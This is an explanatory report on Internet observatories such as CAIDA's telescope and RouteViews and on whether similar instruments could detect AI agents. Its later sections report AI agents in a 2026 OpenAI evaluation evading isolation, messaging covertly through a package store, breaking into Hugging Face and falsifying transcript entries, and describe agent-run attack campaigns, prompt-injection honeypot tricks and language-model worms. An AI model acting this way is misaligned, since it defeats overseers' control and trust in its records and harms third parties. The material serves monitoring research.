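But a study that matches senders with routing data or lists of known attackers needs the real addresses. CAIDA gives them only to vetted researchers who sign an agreement limiting the identifiable details they publish. For years, researchers had to run their programs on CAIDA's virtual machines. The machines now take more than an hour to process an hour of traffic summaries, so they cannot keep up with live data, and CAIDA has begun to offer time on a supercomputer as well.

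Security is another reason for caution, because an attacker who has a list of infected machines can probably break into them. Every machine infected by CodeRedII had an open back door.

Two-way traffic between real users is the hardest data to obtain, because Internet providers treat it as a business secret and worry about their customers' privacy. CAIDA records one commercial backbone link for an hour a month, deletes the contents of the packets and disguises the addresses. It made no recordings between January 2019 and February 2024 because the link's owners kept upgrading it to speeds that CAIDA could not afford to monitor.

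A partner can also impose stricter rules than the researchers want. The commercial provider that hosted CAIDA's prototype IPv6 telescope did not let CAIDA share the data.

### What open data allow, and what they cost

Open archives let outsiders test other people's claims. RIS had published the messages from the day of the Nimda worm, which let Wang and colleagues show that repeated routing tables had inflated the worm's apparent effect. Commercial monitoring services such as Kentik and Catchpoint also use RouteViews data. Smith asks companies like these to acknowledge the source, contribute money if they are successful, and stop sending their customers to RouteViews for technical support.

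Restricted data can still support much research. In its annual report for 2025, CAIDA (2026) counts 162 papers by outside researchers that used its data that year. Nine used telescope data, and 48 cited Internet topology data, including BGP data. But 68 used the backbone recordings, which are also available only on request, so access rules alone cannot explain why so few used the telescope.

Researchers can sometimes use private data without seeing it. For a comparison of flooding attacks from 2019 to 2023, a group led by CAIDA sent companies a list of targets. The companies checked the list against their records and returned the results, which revealed attacks that the academic instruments had missed. This method protects the companies' records, but the researchers have to trust the companies' results.

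Thousands of scripts log in to RouteViews' open collectors every day, which Smith calls unsustainable. The project is replacing these logins with a web page for common queries and a programming interface that requires a verified PeeringDB account for heavy use. CAIDA is starting to require registration for some of its open downloads, partly because funding agencies want reliable counts of users.

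Attackers can also read public data. A hijacker can learn which networks send data to the collectors and design a false route that avoids those networks. CAIDA cites research showing that such attacks can evade current monitoring systems.

Staniford and colleagues raised a similar problem for worms in 2002. If defenders published their analysis during an outbreak, the attacker could learn how far the worm had spread and how well the defenders understood it. If they published everything they received, some organisations would refuse to supply data. Staniford and colleagues expected a "partially open" arrangement in which staff check information before it goes in or out, but warned that checking by hand could slow the work badly.

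### Why nobody is responsible for measuring

CAIDA wrote its specification for the Global Measurement Infrastructure to Improve Internet Security (GMI3S), an NSF-funded design project with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Oregon centre that runs RouteViews, according to CAIDA's *Project Status Report*. The specification starts from the fact that a company can patch its own computers but cannot stop a distant network from accepting a false route to its website. The networks that could prevent the harm often have little reason to do so.

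Forged source addresses are the clearest example. An Internet provider can check the source addresses on its customers' packets and discard packets with forged ones. The provider pays for the filter and risks blocking legitimate traffic, while most of the benefit goes to potential victims of flooding attacks elsewhere. The provider may never notice if the filter fails.

The incentives to measure are weak. Private operators are wary of independent measurement, and no one has the authority to make them collect or share data. Victims may keep quiet about an attack, or may not know that it involved a route hijack. Researchers can therefore observe hijacks for years without learning how much damage they did. Without that evidence, it is hard to argue that anyone should pay for prevention or better measurement.

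CAIDA has an interest in this conclusion because it would be an obvious candidate for the stable funding it recommends. But the argument about forged addresses does not depend on trusting CAIDA, and the five-year gap in its backbone recordings is an example of the harm unstable funding does.

The specification includes three main kinds of measurement:

- **Routes.** The collecting system, GILL, would accept many more volunteers and discard repetitive messages on arrival. Operators sign up on a web form, and the system checks their email address against PeeringDB. In a simulation in which half of all autonomous systems supplied routes instead of 2%, GILL found three times as many peer links and reduced undetected forged-origin hijacks by a third. It processed no more data than RIS and RouteViews do now.
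- **Unsolicited traffic.** Telescopes would also use addresses scattered through busy networks. The first and last addresses of a subnet, and those of routers, should receive almost no legitimate traffic from outside. CAIDA has identified up to 58 subnet addresses of this kind at San Diego's supercomputer centre, compared with nearly 11 million addresses in the existing telescope.
- **Test packets.** Researchers would send probes from many locations, but only through a set of approved functions, so that a careless experiment could not easily harm the host's network. CAIDA already has about 300 such locations.

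GILL does not keep a historical archive by default, although CAIDA argues that researchers and policymakers need one. The specification therefore also proposes permanent archives, perhaps three around the world, that would copy one another's data so that no single country appeared to be in control. Other organisations would collect the data, and at least one group would be responsible for analysing it.

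Building all of this would cost more than the NSF programme could provide. CAIDA applied for money to build only the system for test packets and the supporting datasets, and the application was still pending in June 2026.

### A disease-control centre for worms

Staniford and colleagues had proposed a much more active institution. In 2002, people identified new worms mainly through informal messages on a few mailing lists, which took hours. The researchers wanted a "Cyber-Center for Disease Control", modelled on the American public-health agency, with six roles. Parts of each role now exist in different hands:

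| Role | What the centre would do | Who does some of it now |
|---|---|---|
| Identify outbreaks | Deploy sensors too varied or secret for a worm to avoid, and keep several communication channels | University telescopes, GreyNoise, and volunteers who send logs to DShield |
| Analyse the worm | Keep experts on call, with a test laboratory and a library of earlier worms | Security companies, and academics who often publish much later |
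| Fight infections | Send descriptions of the worm to programs that can block it | Individual network operators |
| Anticipate new methods | Track newly popular applications and how a worm might exploit them | Security companies and researchers |
| Prepare detectors | Support software that understands those applications' traffic | Developers of tools such as Zeek |
| Resist future threats | Fund safer designs and test applications against a standard | Software makers and researchers |

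Government agencies fill some of the gaps. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, for example, publishes warnings about flaws that attackers are using. But no agency has the network of sensors and blocking programs that Staniford and colleagues imagined.

To stop a fast worm, blocking programs would have to run on a very large number of networks or in the Internet's backbone. Someone would have to decide who controlled them, which networks had to accept them, and who would pay if they blocked the wrong traffic. Any worm defence that acts on other people's traffic would raise these questions. In routing, ARTEMIS largely avoids them because it defends only the prefixes of the operator that installed it. GMI3S does not attempt to block worms.

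Staniford and colleagues also weighed a national centre against an international one. A national centre would have a simpler mission and clearer accountability, but an international one would have partners abroad who were awake if a worm appeared during the American night.

### Money, staff and faulty instruments

CAIDA spent $4.26 million in 2025, with about 47% going to pay and benefits and 30% to the university's overheads. It had 13 staff, plus students and a postdoctoral researcher. The US Energy Information Administration, which CAIDA lists among the stable data organisations in other fields, had a budget of $135 million in fiscal year 2024.

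CAIDA's annual report lists 13 sources of funding. Four ended in 2025, including GMI3S and an agreement to support the amateur radio network and the telescope. Three more were due to end in 2026. An earlier NSF grant for sustaining the telescope had already ended. CAIDA won money for five new projects in 2025, but it mostly pays for new tools, datasets and teaching. Some maintenance has to be done as part of these projects. For example, the first task of *CANIS*, a telescope project funded until September 2028, is to replace the packet-recording system.

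The observatories also have few staff. CAIDA had no data administrator for almost a year, and it did not compile its report on 2025 until June 2026. RouteViews had six team members and 55 collectors in March 2026. The NSF grant for GMI3S, one of two for RouteViews' work with CAIDA, had already ended.

Donated services can disappear too. Google put the RouteViews archive into a searchable database for a small group of researchers, then lost the staff it needed to make the changes they requested. CAIDA concluded that volunteer arrangements are unreliable for large storage and processing jobs.

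This underfunded work includes checking the instruments. For routing data, CAIDA has written a program that finds corrupted archive files and traces each error to the bytes that caused it. A second tool filters out bursts of noisy updates and can shrink files by up to 95%.

For the telescope, CAIDA planned these checks under *CANIS*, with target dates in the second half of 2026:

1. Count packets at the network card, the software switch and the recording programs, so that a difference between the counts reveals where packets went missing.
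2. Check each day for the expected probes from Alpha Strike, Leitwert and Censys, which scan the Internet regularly.
3. Set aside one /24 that answers test packets from CAIDA's other machines, and keep its replies out of the recordings. If the tests fail, the route to the telescope may be broken.
4. Use RouteViews data to watch for anyone else announcing the telescope's prefixes, and compare the announcements with ARDC's list of loans.

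CAIDA also planned to publish the telescope's status automatically.

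## What existing sensors have seen of AI agents

CAIDA's planned checks can show whether the telescope recorded every packet it should have, but not what kind of program sent each one. A connection request from an AI agent looks the same as one from a simple script. Evidence about agents therefore comes mostly from decoys that answer connection requests, from websites, and from the internal records of organisations that ran agents or were attacked by them.

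### A honeypot that asks questions

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI systems, adapted Cowrie, a honeypot that imitates a poorly protected server, to look for attackers that use a language model. Attackers log in over SSH, a protocol for typing commands on a distant machine. Palisade made its honeypots easy to find through Shodan and Censys, search engines that list machines on the Internet.

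The honeypot applies two tests:

1. Some of its replies contain instructions or clues in plain English, such as a line stating that the password is the name of the first US president. An ordinary script can't understand the clue and carries on with its fixed commands. A language model may act on it, and so may a person.
2. It measures how quickly the response arrives. In Palisade's own trials, agents often responded in under about 1.5 seconds, while people usually took noticeably longer.

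Palisade counts a session that passes the first test as a potential agent and one that passes both as a confirmed agent. It published early figures after three months, and Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, the project's web page, gives later totals:

| | First three months | Up to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 7,584,034 | 16,629,593 |
| Potential agents | 7 | 14 |
| Confirmed agents | 1 | 3 |
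| Potential agents per million attempts | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Confirmed agents per million attempts | 0.13 | 0.18 |

The early post puts the share of attacks by AI at about 0.0001%. That figure counts all seven potential agents, although Palisade thought at least one was probably a person because its replies often took more than ten seconds. With only the confirmed agent, the share is about 0.000013%.

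Both percentages are based on counts of attempts, so they don't measure the share of attackers that use AI. The busiest address made 156,368 of the attempts. The 14 potential agents were 14 attempts from only seven addresses, two of which are almost adjacent and may belong to the same operator.

Palisade had not yet measured the accuracy of its tests when it published the early figures. The session it counted as confirmed responded in 1.6 seconds on average, so the time limit was approximate. An agent that ignored the planted instructions would have looked like an ordinary script. Palisade expected to need to update the instructions as models became harder to trick. But it argued that agents could not easily avoid the response-time test, because adding delays would slow a mass attack.

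A better test would still have missed agents that never tried to log in. The decoys imitated badly protected SSH servers, and the largest campaign described below, in 2026, targeted a different kind of software.

### Hundreds of agents and two addresses

GreyNoise's *AI Orchestrated Campaign Against PaperCut NG/MF* describes attacks on print-management software. GreyNoise, which uses decoys as sensors, had been tracking attacks from one address since early July 2026. On 31 August, four days after PaperCut's makers published a security warning, someone (probably a Russian speaker) began using that address to prepare attacks on the software. The attacker used Codex, OpenAI's program for running coding agents, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

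| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker creates an empty workspace and downloads PaperCut |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in, at an organisation in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Administrator control of that organisation's Windows network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The main campaign starts and reaches 11 organisations in 26 seconds |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |

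The attacker broke into at least 440 PaperCut installations, belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries, but gained administrator control of the whole network at only 12 of them.

The attacker's own files are better evidence that an agent was at work than the attack's speed, because Slammer, a very simple program, spread even faster. The security company Blackpoint Cyber recovered some of these files from an exposed directory, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*. Blackpoint's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes notes used to continue the project from one session to the next, which listed finished work, obstacles and next steps. Blackpoint found that the notes were consistent with two tools that give agents a lasting memory and coordinate their work.

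GreyNoise does not explain how it identified the agents. Its timeline includes events that a decoy elsewhere on the Internet could not have recorded, such as the software prompting the attacker for permission to continue, so the company must have had another source, probably on the attacker's machines. It also does not explain how it arrived at "hundreds" of agents. In the timeline, it reports hundreds of SSH sessions to one of the machines that ran the campaign, but a single agent can open several sessions.

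The attacker had told the system to avoid 28 countries, but GreyNoise lists 20 of the 440 installations in eight of them, including nine in South Africa. The company calls this an example of "Agents Gone Wild", but says it does not know the cause. Either of two steps the attacker took could have let in the wrong targets without any agent disobeying an instruction. The attacker had sorted targets with a free database of address locations, which may have contained errors, and then added results from another source the next morning, after setting the list of countries to avoid.

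A network telescope would probably have recorded little of this campaign. The attacker took many targets from Netlas.io, a commercial service that scans the Internet and sells the results, so the agents had less need to probe addresses at random. GreyNoise lists only two addresses from which the attacker ran the campaign, so an analyst counting senders would have found two machines even though hundreds of agents were running.

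Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also identified an agent from an attacker's own files in a different campaign. Session logs and configuration files showed that the attacker had mainly used the program Hermes Agent with a DeepSeek model. The files also helped rule out a larger role for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its history contained ten entries: connection tests, checks of which model was running, and a request to install a package.

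*An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), a summary from UT Austin's security centre RSOC, appears to describe the same case. According to the recovered log, the agent found only 84 live installations of one product, judged that it probably couldn't break into any of them, and searched for a more widely used product instead. A recording of its traffic might have shown that the agent changed targets, but not why.

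### What traffic shows without the attacker's logs

Investigators are less certain when they have no such logs. GreyNoise's *99 IPs but a C2 ain’t one* describes a campaign in October and November 2026 that affected at least 22 organisations using Check Point's security-management servers. GreyNoise recorded more than 1,400 network sessions and 800 command lines, far more detail than a telescope could provide. GreyNoise still says only that it "believes" and "suspects" that the attacker used AI agents, and it also found signs of a person typing commands.

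Some of GreyNoise's clues are ambiguous. After gaining direct access to one server, the attacker went back to a less direct route. GreyNoise suggests this might reflect a problem in a system of several agents, but a person who forgot about the direct access might have done the same. The stolen results from one bulk task were in numerical order by address, which suggests automation, but an ordinary script could easily produce that order.

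Fingerprints, the sets of technical details that programs reveal when they open connections, did not settle the question either. GreyNoise published one for the attacker's SSH software but warned that it was common and would be useful only alongside other evidence. Even a rare fingerprint would identify only the software that opened the connection and would not show whether a language model had decided to open it.

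The attacker used 99 addresses, each belonging to an exit of a commercial privacy service or to a device the attacker had already taken over. As in the PaperCut campaign, the number of agents can't be reliably estimated from the number of source addresses.

A program that requests a web page usually sends its name, which gives website operators another clue. Anthropic's crawler, which collects web pages, sends the name ClaudeBot, but any program can send that name. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are posing as AI crawlers to hunt for exposed credentials* reports that between 28 July and 23 August 2026, GreyNoise recorded scanners using six crawler names belonging to four AI companies. The scanners were searching websites for passwords and configuration files that the owners had left exposed.

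PPC Land's *Scanners posing as ClaudeBot hunt credential files from 824 addresses* describes scanners that used forged crawler names. Some of the names could not have been genuine, because two Amazon names did not match the ones Amazon documents and no real Google crawler sends the name Google-Extended. According to the article, a website should accept a visitor as the real crawler only if the fingerprint matches and the address is on the company's published list.

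Any count of AI visitors that relies on the names they send is inflated by forged names and misses agents that operate an ordinary browser and send the browser's name. Many of the people who publish figures sell protection against unwanted automated traffic, so they may also gain from a high count. Palisade cites security reports that attribute nearly half of all Internet traffic to bots, but those bots include search engines and simple scripts as well as AI agents.

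More accurate counts would still mostly measure traffic between programs and websites. PPC Land reports that PatronView recorded 117,000 page reads a day from Amazon's crawler and blocked it in August 2026. A crawler that downloads pages in bulk doesn't need a language model to choose its actions, and its requests contain no information about messages between agents.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face attack

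The records of a July 2026 incident do contain many messages among agents. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws and meant to isolate the agents from one another. Many communicated anyway through Artifactory, an internal store where they fetched software packages. Some then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI and Hugging Face each noticed part of what was happening. The entries about OpenAI come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

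| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI | An agent using a message board, and forbidden access to the Internet |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security responders | One machine probing many ports, which they traced to agents using the software store as a message board |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security responders | An outage of the store, then signs that somebody had taken administrator control of it |
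| By 13 July | Hugging Face | A break-in to its production systems |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security responders | Unusual account activity connected with the store |
| 20 July | Both companies | Evidence that they were investigating the same incident |

Ordinary signs of trouble triggered OpenAI's alerts in June and July, namely a port scan, an outage and odd account activity. None of the alerts was designed to detect agents messaging each other. After the June alert, staff on duty knew about the message board but advised that the test did not need to stop. After the July outage, OpenAI took the store offline and repaired it, then resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not yet understand why the messages mattered.

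Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on OpenAI's admission that some early signs could have led to a faster response.

Hugging Face found the break-in with a language model that sorts security warnings and looks for connections among them. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible but did not know which model powered the agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

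The two investigations came together on 20 July:

1. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted the company.
2. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in response to its own break-in.
3. Its investigators had also come across the name of OpenAI's software store and the same account on the outside service.

OpenAI's logs recorded what its agents had been doing, and Hugging Face's recorded the damage on its side. When the companies compared information, a few matching details were enough to connect the two. Neither company had to publish its full logs.

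The dates of OpenAI's internal alerts come from OpenAI itself. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its main findings, but the independent researchers who later studied the agents' behaviour did not examine how OpenAI detected the incident.

Hugging Face initially counted more than 17,000 events in the attack. A later reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company combined its own platform logs with logs from an outside machine that the agents had used. It first tried to analyse the commands with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, so it used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in-house.

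According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

### Counting the agents and their messages

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' own records. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and were not paid, but accepted free use of its models. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report.

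An estimated 1,200 agents used the main message board, and an estimated 700 of them took part in the attack. Together, the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never joined the board.

To count the messages, Wijk and colleagues had to reassemble them. OpenAI copied the relevant part of the store on 20 July, and the copy contained about 20 million files and folders. Agents had started the names of their messages with the same two letters, which narrowed the search to 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments, because the agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. After reassembly, the researchers found about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, with a few thousand more likely among the entries they had not classified. Counting every entry would have produced a total about 17 times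 as high.

The number of agents on the board grew from one on the evening of 8 July to more than 50 within a few hours. This growth cannot be interpreted like a worm's, because a curve fitted to the daily counts would partly measure when OpenAI started and stopped its tests. OpenAI launched new groups of agents on 10 and 11 July, and many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July for reasons the researchers could not determine.

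What the researchers could see also depended on how the records were selected. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which recorded individual agents' actions and written reasoning. It had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, so agents that used the board but took no part in the attack were probably missing. OpenAI later supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, selected by searching for agents that had used the board.

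To check the final set of about 1,300 transcripts, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many transcripts had gaps, so the set captured only a little over 90% of what the agents had done there.

Agents also exchanged messages elsewhere, including on outside services and in Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board contained at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the software store. Wijk and colleagues thought this estimate was consistent with their findings but did not check it carefully.

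Some agents had interfered with the records. At least 96 transcripts contained false entries, which showed an agent running one command when it had secretly run another. The researchers found only small, obvious tests of this, but could not rule out subtler cases. By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to the system that held the message board, a day before OpenAI copied it. The researchers think it unlikely that agents changed much there. A worm's author can send false packets to a network telescope, but normally can't alter the recording afterwards.

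There was also too much text for anyone to read in the time available. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. The researchers relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack, to analyze them, and used about $400,000 in credits. They checked the agents' work where they could, but some mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

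## Whether a shared observatory could watch agent traffic

Wijk and colleagues could study the agents' message board because OpenAI handed over its records after the attack. A shared observatory would have to gather comparable evidence before any attack, from many organisations that have no incident to explain. Certain features of the Internet let network telescopes and route collectors do this cheaply. The table pairs each feature with its nearest counterpart among agents. Here, "endpoint" means any agent or tool that others can contact.

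| Instrument | Feature it relies on | Nearest counterpart among agents |
|---|---|---|
| Telescope | A known address space | Public registries of agents and tools |
| Telescope | Contact that strays into unused parts | Calls to decoy tools, or messages to decoy agent accounts |
| Telescope | A known sampling fraction | The decoys' share of all endpoints |
| Route collector | A common protocol | Shared formats for calling tools and for messages between agents |
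| Route collector | Messages that networks already exchange | Registry updates, and message records that operators export |
| Route collector | Contributors who gain by sharing | Operators who want warning of attacks |

### Registries and decoys

A telescope's operator knows what share of IPv4 the telescope covers, but nobody has a complete list of agents and tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,000 tools from public repositories, all built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to tools. The study calls its results a lower bound, because developers also distribute tools in other ways.

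Agents also change the registries by adding to them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, cites research by the UK's AI Security Institute that found signs of AI authorship in 6% of MCP tools in early 2025 and 62% a year later. In AI Village, a long-running experiment, a group of agents built their own public contact page and added themselves to agent registries.

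Stray contact is harder to reproduce among agents. A worm probes unused addresses because it picks targets by guessing, whereas an agent usually picks a tool by its description or contacts a partner it already has. An agent that needs exchange rates will ignore an account with no description, so a decoy has to look useful, for example by offering currency conversion. Honest agents will then call it too, whereas nobody has a good reason to send packets to an unused address. The operator would have to read the requests to separate attacks from ordinary business, and would have to give honest callers a correct answer or waste their time.

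Some hostile messages reach any agent that reads them. Reid and colleagues cite a study of Moltbook, a social network for agents, that found 506 attempted prompt injections in 72 hours. A prompt injection is text containing instructions meant to hijack an agent that reads it. One account had posted 60 copies of the same attack. Such messages are the closest equivalent of background radiation, because a decoy account could collect them just by reading public posts, without advertising anything.

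A decoy can read everything it receives, even over an encrypted connection, because it is one end of that connection. This would give it an advantage over a silent telescope.

### A hypothetical set of decoys

Suppose a researcher places 100 decoys among 100,000 endpoints, and an agent contacts one endpoint a minute, chosen uniformly at random. Each contact has a chance of p = 100/100,000 = 0.001 of reaching a decoy. The telescope formulas then apply directly:

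- The mean wait for the first contact is 1/p = 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours.
- The wait for a 95% chance of detection is ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) = 2,994 minutes, or about 50 hours.

If the agent chooses by relevance and is 50 times less likely to choose any given decoy than any given real endpoint, the chance per contact falls to about 1 in 50,000. The mean wait becomes about 35 days, and reaching a 95% chance of detection takes about 104 days.

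The researcher would also undercount the agents. If 1,000 such agents were active, they would make 1,000 contacts a minute, and about one every 50 minutes would reach a decoy. A researcher who believed that the agents chose uniformly would multiply that rate by 1,000, get about 20 contacts a minute, and conclude that only 20 agents were active.

The factor of 50 is invented, and the real one would differ between tasks and between models. Researchers could estimate it by giving their own agents ordinary tasks and counting how often the agents chose a decoy. The result would hold only for agents and tasks similar to those tested.

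Even a correct factor would not help if agents keep returning to the same endpoints. Suppose each agent picks 20 endpoints at random on its first day and uses no others. The chance that none is a decoy is 0.999^20, or 98%, so the decoys would never record 98% of these agents, however long the decoys ran. Slammer's faulty number generator had a similar effect, confining many copies of the worm to addresses that no telescope monitored.

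### What contagion changes

A prompt injection can instruct an agent to send the same message to other agents. Researchers call such a self-spreading message a language-model worm, and its growth would shorten the wait considerably. Suppose the message can hijack agents at 10,000 of the 100,000 endpoints, one of them is hijacked at the start, and each hijacked agent contacts one random endpoint a minute. The number of hijacked agents at first doubles about every seven minutes. Under the logistic model, the expected number of copies the decoys have received reaches one after about 46 minutes, when the worm has hijacked around 100 agents.

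If agents are 50 times less likely to choose a decoy, the wait is about 88 minutes instead of 35 days. But by then the worm has hijacked about 3,900 agents, or 39% of those it can reach. Decoys that agents tend to avoid might still confirm that an outbreak is under way, but would give little warning.

Contagion among agents may also take routes that involve no random contact. Reid and colleagues describe three:

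- **Shared tools.** An attacker alters a popular tool, and every agent that calls it receives the attacker's instructions.
- **Trust.** A hijacked agent writes to its usual partners, which tend to accept what it sends.
- **Public signals.** Many agents react to the same price or reputation score, and their reactions change it for the next agent.

Decoys would be poorly placed to detect any of these because they have no usual partners and publish no prices that other agents follow. A decoy that called popular tools and checked their replies could detect some altered replies, but it would be testing known endpoints instead of waiting for stray traffic.

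The case for a shared observatory is still strongest for contagion. Reid and colleagues point out that each organisation might notice only a small local anomaly, such as an unexpected request or an oddly worded message, while the same instructions were running in many other organisations.

Traffic volume may reveal little, because a hijacked agent can hide the instructions that hijacked it in a reply it was going to send anyway. It can also reword them, so analysts could not count on finding identical copies as they did with Slammer.

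Some harmful coordination needs no messages. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose by roughly 36%, although the programs had no explicit way to communicate. Language-model agents, which the study did not cover, could settle on high prices in the same way by watching each other's prices. An observatory would need price records to detect this.

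### Messages that nobody passes on

Route collectors depend on BGP's common format and on networks passing routes to their neighbours. This lets a few hundred volunteers supply RouteViews with routes announced by tens of thousands of other networks. An agent's message normally goes to one recipient, which has no reason to pass it on, so an observatory could record it only with the cooperation of somebody at one end of the exchange.

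Partial coverage is therefore much less useful than in routing. Suppose the operators of 30% of agents contribute their records, and agents contact each other at random. The records would include the 51% of messages that have a contributor's agent on at least one end. But if a worm passed through six agents in five messages, the records would include all five only about 9% of the time. Investigators would usually have only fragments of the path, and the source might be missing.

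Agents do have some common formats, such as MCP for calls to tools and Google's A2A protocol for messages between agents. These standardise how a message travels but not what it contains. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes another protocol, in which agents use ordinary language to agree on a more efficient data format for the rest of the exchange. A collector would need to know each new format to interpret what followed. Reid and colleagues warn that agents' communication could drift into forms that people cannot read without special tools.

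Encryption is a bigger obstacle to watching agent traffic than it is to running decoys. An Internet provider between two agents can record which machines connected, when, and roughly how much data they exchanged, but it can't read the messages. An observatory would have to get its records from the parties at the ends of the connection, each of which sees only part of the agent's activity. The company that hosts the language model receives the model's input and output text, but no record of what the agent then does elsewhere. A tool's operator receives only the requests to that tool.

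Much agent traffic never leaves one organisation. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies and found that, as of mid-2026, deliberate coordination among agents was rare. The main exception was coding products, in which one agent divides a task among several worker agents. Unlike a network, which has to announce its routes, a company can keep its own agents' messages private.

Payments are a more promising case because an intermediary already receives standard records. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. A payment network could publish daily totals of these purchases without revealing who bought what. The totals would miss agents that don't declare themselves and anything agents do besides spending money.

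Contributors would also have less reason to share than the networks that volunteer for RouteViews. A company that exported its agents' message records could reveal its customers and suppliers, and the value of the warnings it got in return would depend on how many others had joined. Some companies would lose by taking part. If pricing agents collude, their owners profit at their customers' expense, so Reid and colleagues argue that a marketplace would have to make monitoring compulsory.

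### Agent traffic matrices

Pooled records would need a compact form. Tsoukatos, Jananthan and Kepner (2026), in *Agentic Network Traffic Monitoring*, propose one based on traffic matrices, which network researchers already use for packets. The authors are from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the US Air Force. In their September 2026 paper, each row of the matrix stands for a sender and each column for a recipient. The entry for messages from agent i to agent j is

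A(i, j) = v + u√−1

where v is the number of messages delivered and u the number that failed. If an agent tried to send another 40 messages and five failed, the entry would be 35 + 5√−1. The complex number is a way of keeping two counts in one cell. Tsoukatos and colleagues track failures because agents often time out or abandon a task. Most pairs of agents never communicate, so the software stores only the entries that are not zero.

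They keep two matrices. The end-to-end matrix records the original sender and final recipient of each message, and the all-hops matrix records every step in between. If agent 4 reaches agent 1 through agent 2, the end-to-end matrix gains one message from 4 to 1. The all-hops matrix gains one from 4 to 2 and another from 2 to 1.

To try this out, the researchers built a simulation in which an orchestrator, a coordinating agent that stays in one corner of a grid, sends five subagents to explore. Each subagent can see only the three-by-three block of squares around it, and reports what it finds. The researchers ran four scenarios with the same map:

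| Scenario | Rule for messages | Pattern in the matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The orchestrator can reach every subagent at any distance | Only the orchestrator's row and column have entries, and the two matrices are identical |
| Daisy chain | Messages travel at most 20 squares, and subagents relay them | The end-to-end matrix has the baseline's shape, but the all-hops matrix shows the relays |
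| Hierarchy | Two subagents direct the other three | The matrices are identical to each other and show the chain of command |
| Short-range daisy chain | Messages travel at most 5 squares | Many messages fail |

The part of the baseline matrix that covers messages between subagents should be empty, so such a message would stand out immediately. Tsoukatos and colleagues suggest that departures from a hierarchy would be equally easy to spot.

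They did not test a detector or use real traffic. The baseline agents follow simple rules, such as sending the nearest available subagent to the nearest unexplored square. The paper lists a language model only as a possible variation. One simulated network also carries and logs every message, and an outside observatory would have no equivalent.

An analyst must know the intended chain of command to recognise a departure from it. A company may know this chain for its own agents, but a large population of unrelated agents doesn't have one. The matrix also doesn't record message content, so a malicious order sent along an approved link would add one to the same cell as a harmless order.

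In principle, several operators could pool their matrices by adding them together, since successes and failures would add up separately. They would have to use the same identifier for the same agent and count a message only once when both its sender and its recipient reported it.

### Proposals for shared monitoring

Researchers have proposed identifiers for AI agents for several years. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) suggests attaching them to an agent's requests to show that an agent is involved and perhaps which one. An identifier could link to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, the tools the agent can use and the people responsible for it. The paper also proposes real-time monitoring, which can flag bad behaviour without keeping a record of it, and activity logs for later investigation.

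The deployer, the company that runs an agent for its users, already receives the agent's inputs and outputs, so these measures need few new sensors. To find problems involving several agents, a monitor could combine their data and raise an alarm when, for example, the agents' prices moved together. For agents that people run themselves, the paper suggests relying on cloud companies and the services that agents use. A bank, for instance, could refuse requests from agents without an identifier.

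*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond and colleagues, gives the main reason to look beyond single agents: a system can work as intended locally and still contribute to serious harm globally. It recommends monitoring networks of AI systems as a whole and watching for correlated behaviour, which is likely when many agents use the same model.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* also proposes agent channels, which would separate agents' traffic from other traffic. One version would give agents their own block of IP addresses. Existing instruments could then be much more useful, because any website or network telescope could recognise packets from that block as agent traffic. If a language-model worm spread, a service could close its agent channel and keep the one for people open.

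Chan and colleagues expected agents to use such channels if the channels were faster or simpler than ordinary websites. They warned that this incentive might not last, because agents could soon learn to use websites designed for people. Reid and colleagues report that OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in January 2026, can already check in for flights and deal with customer-service systems.

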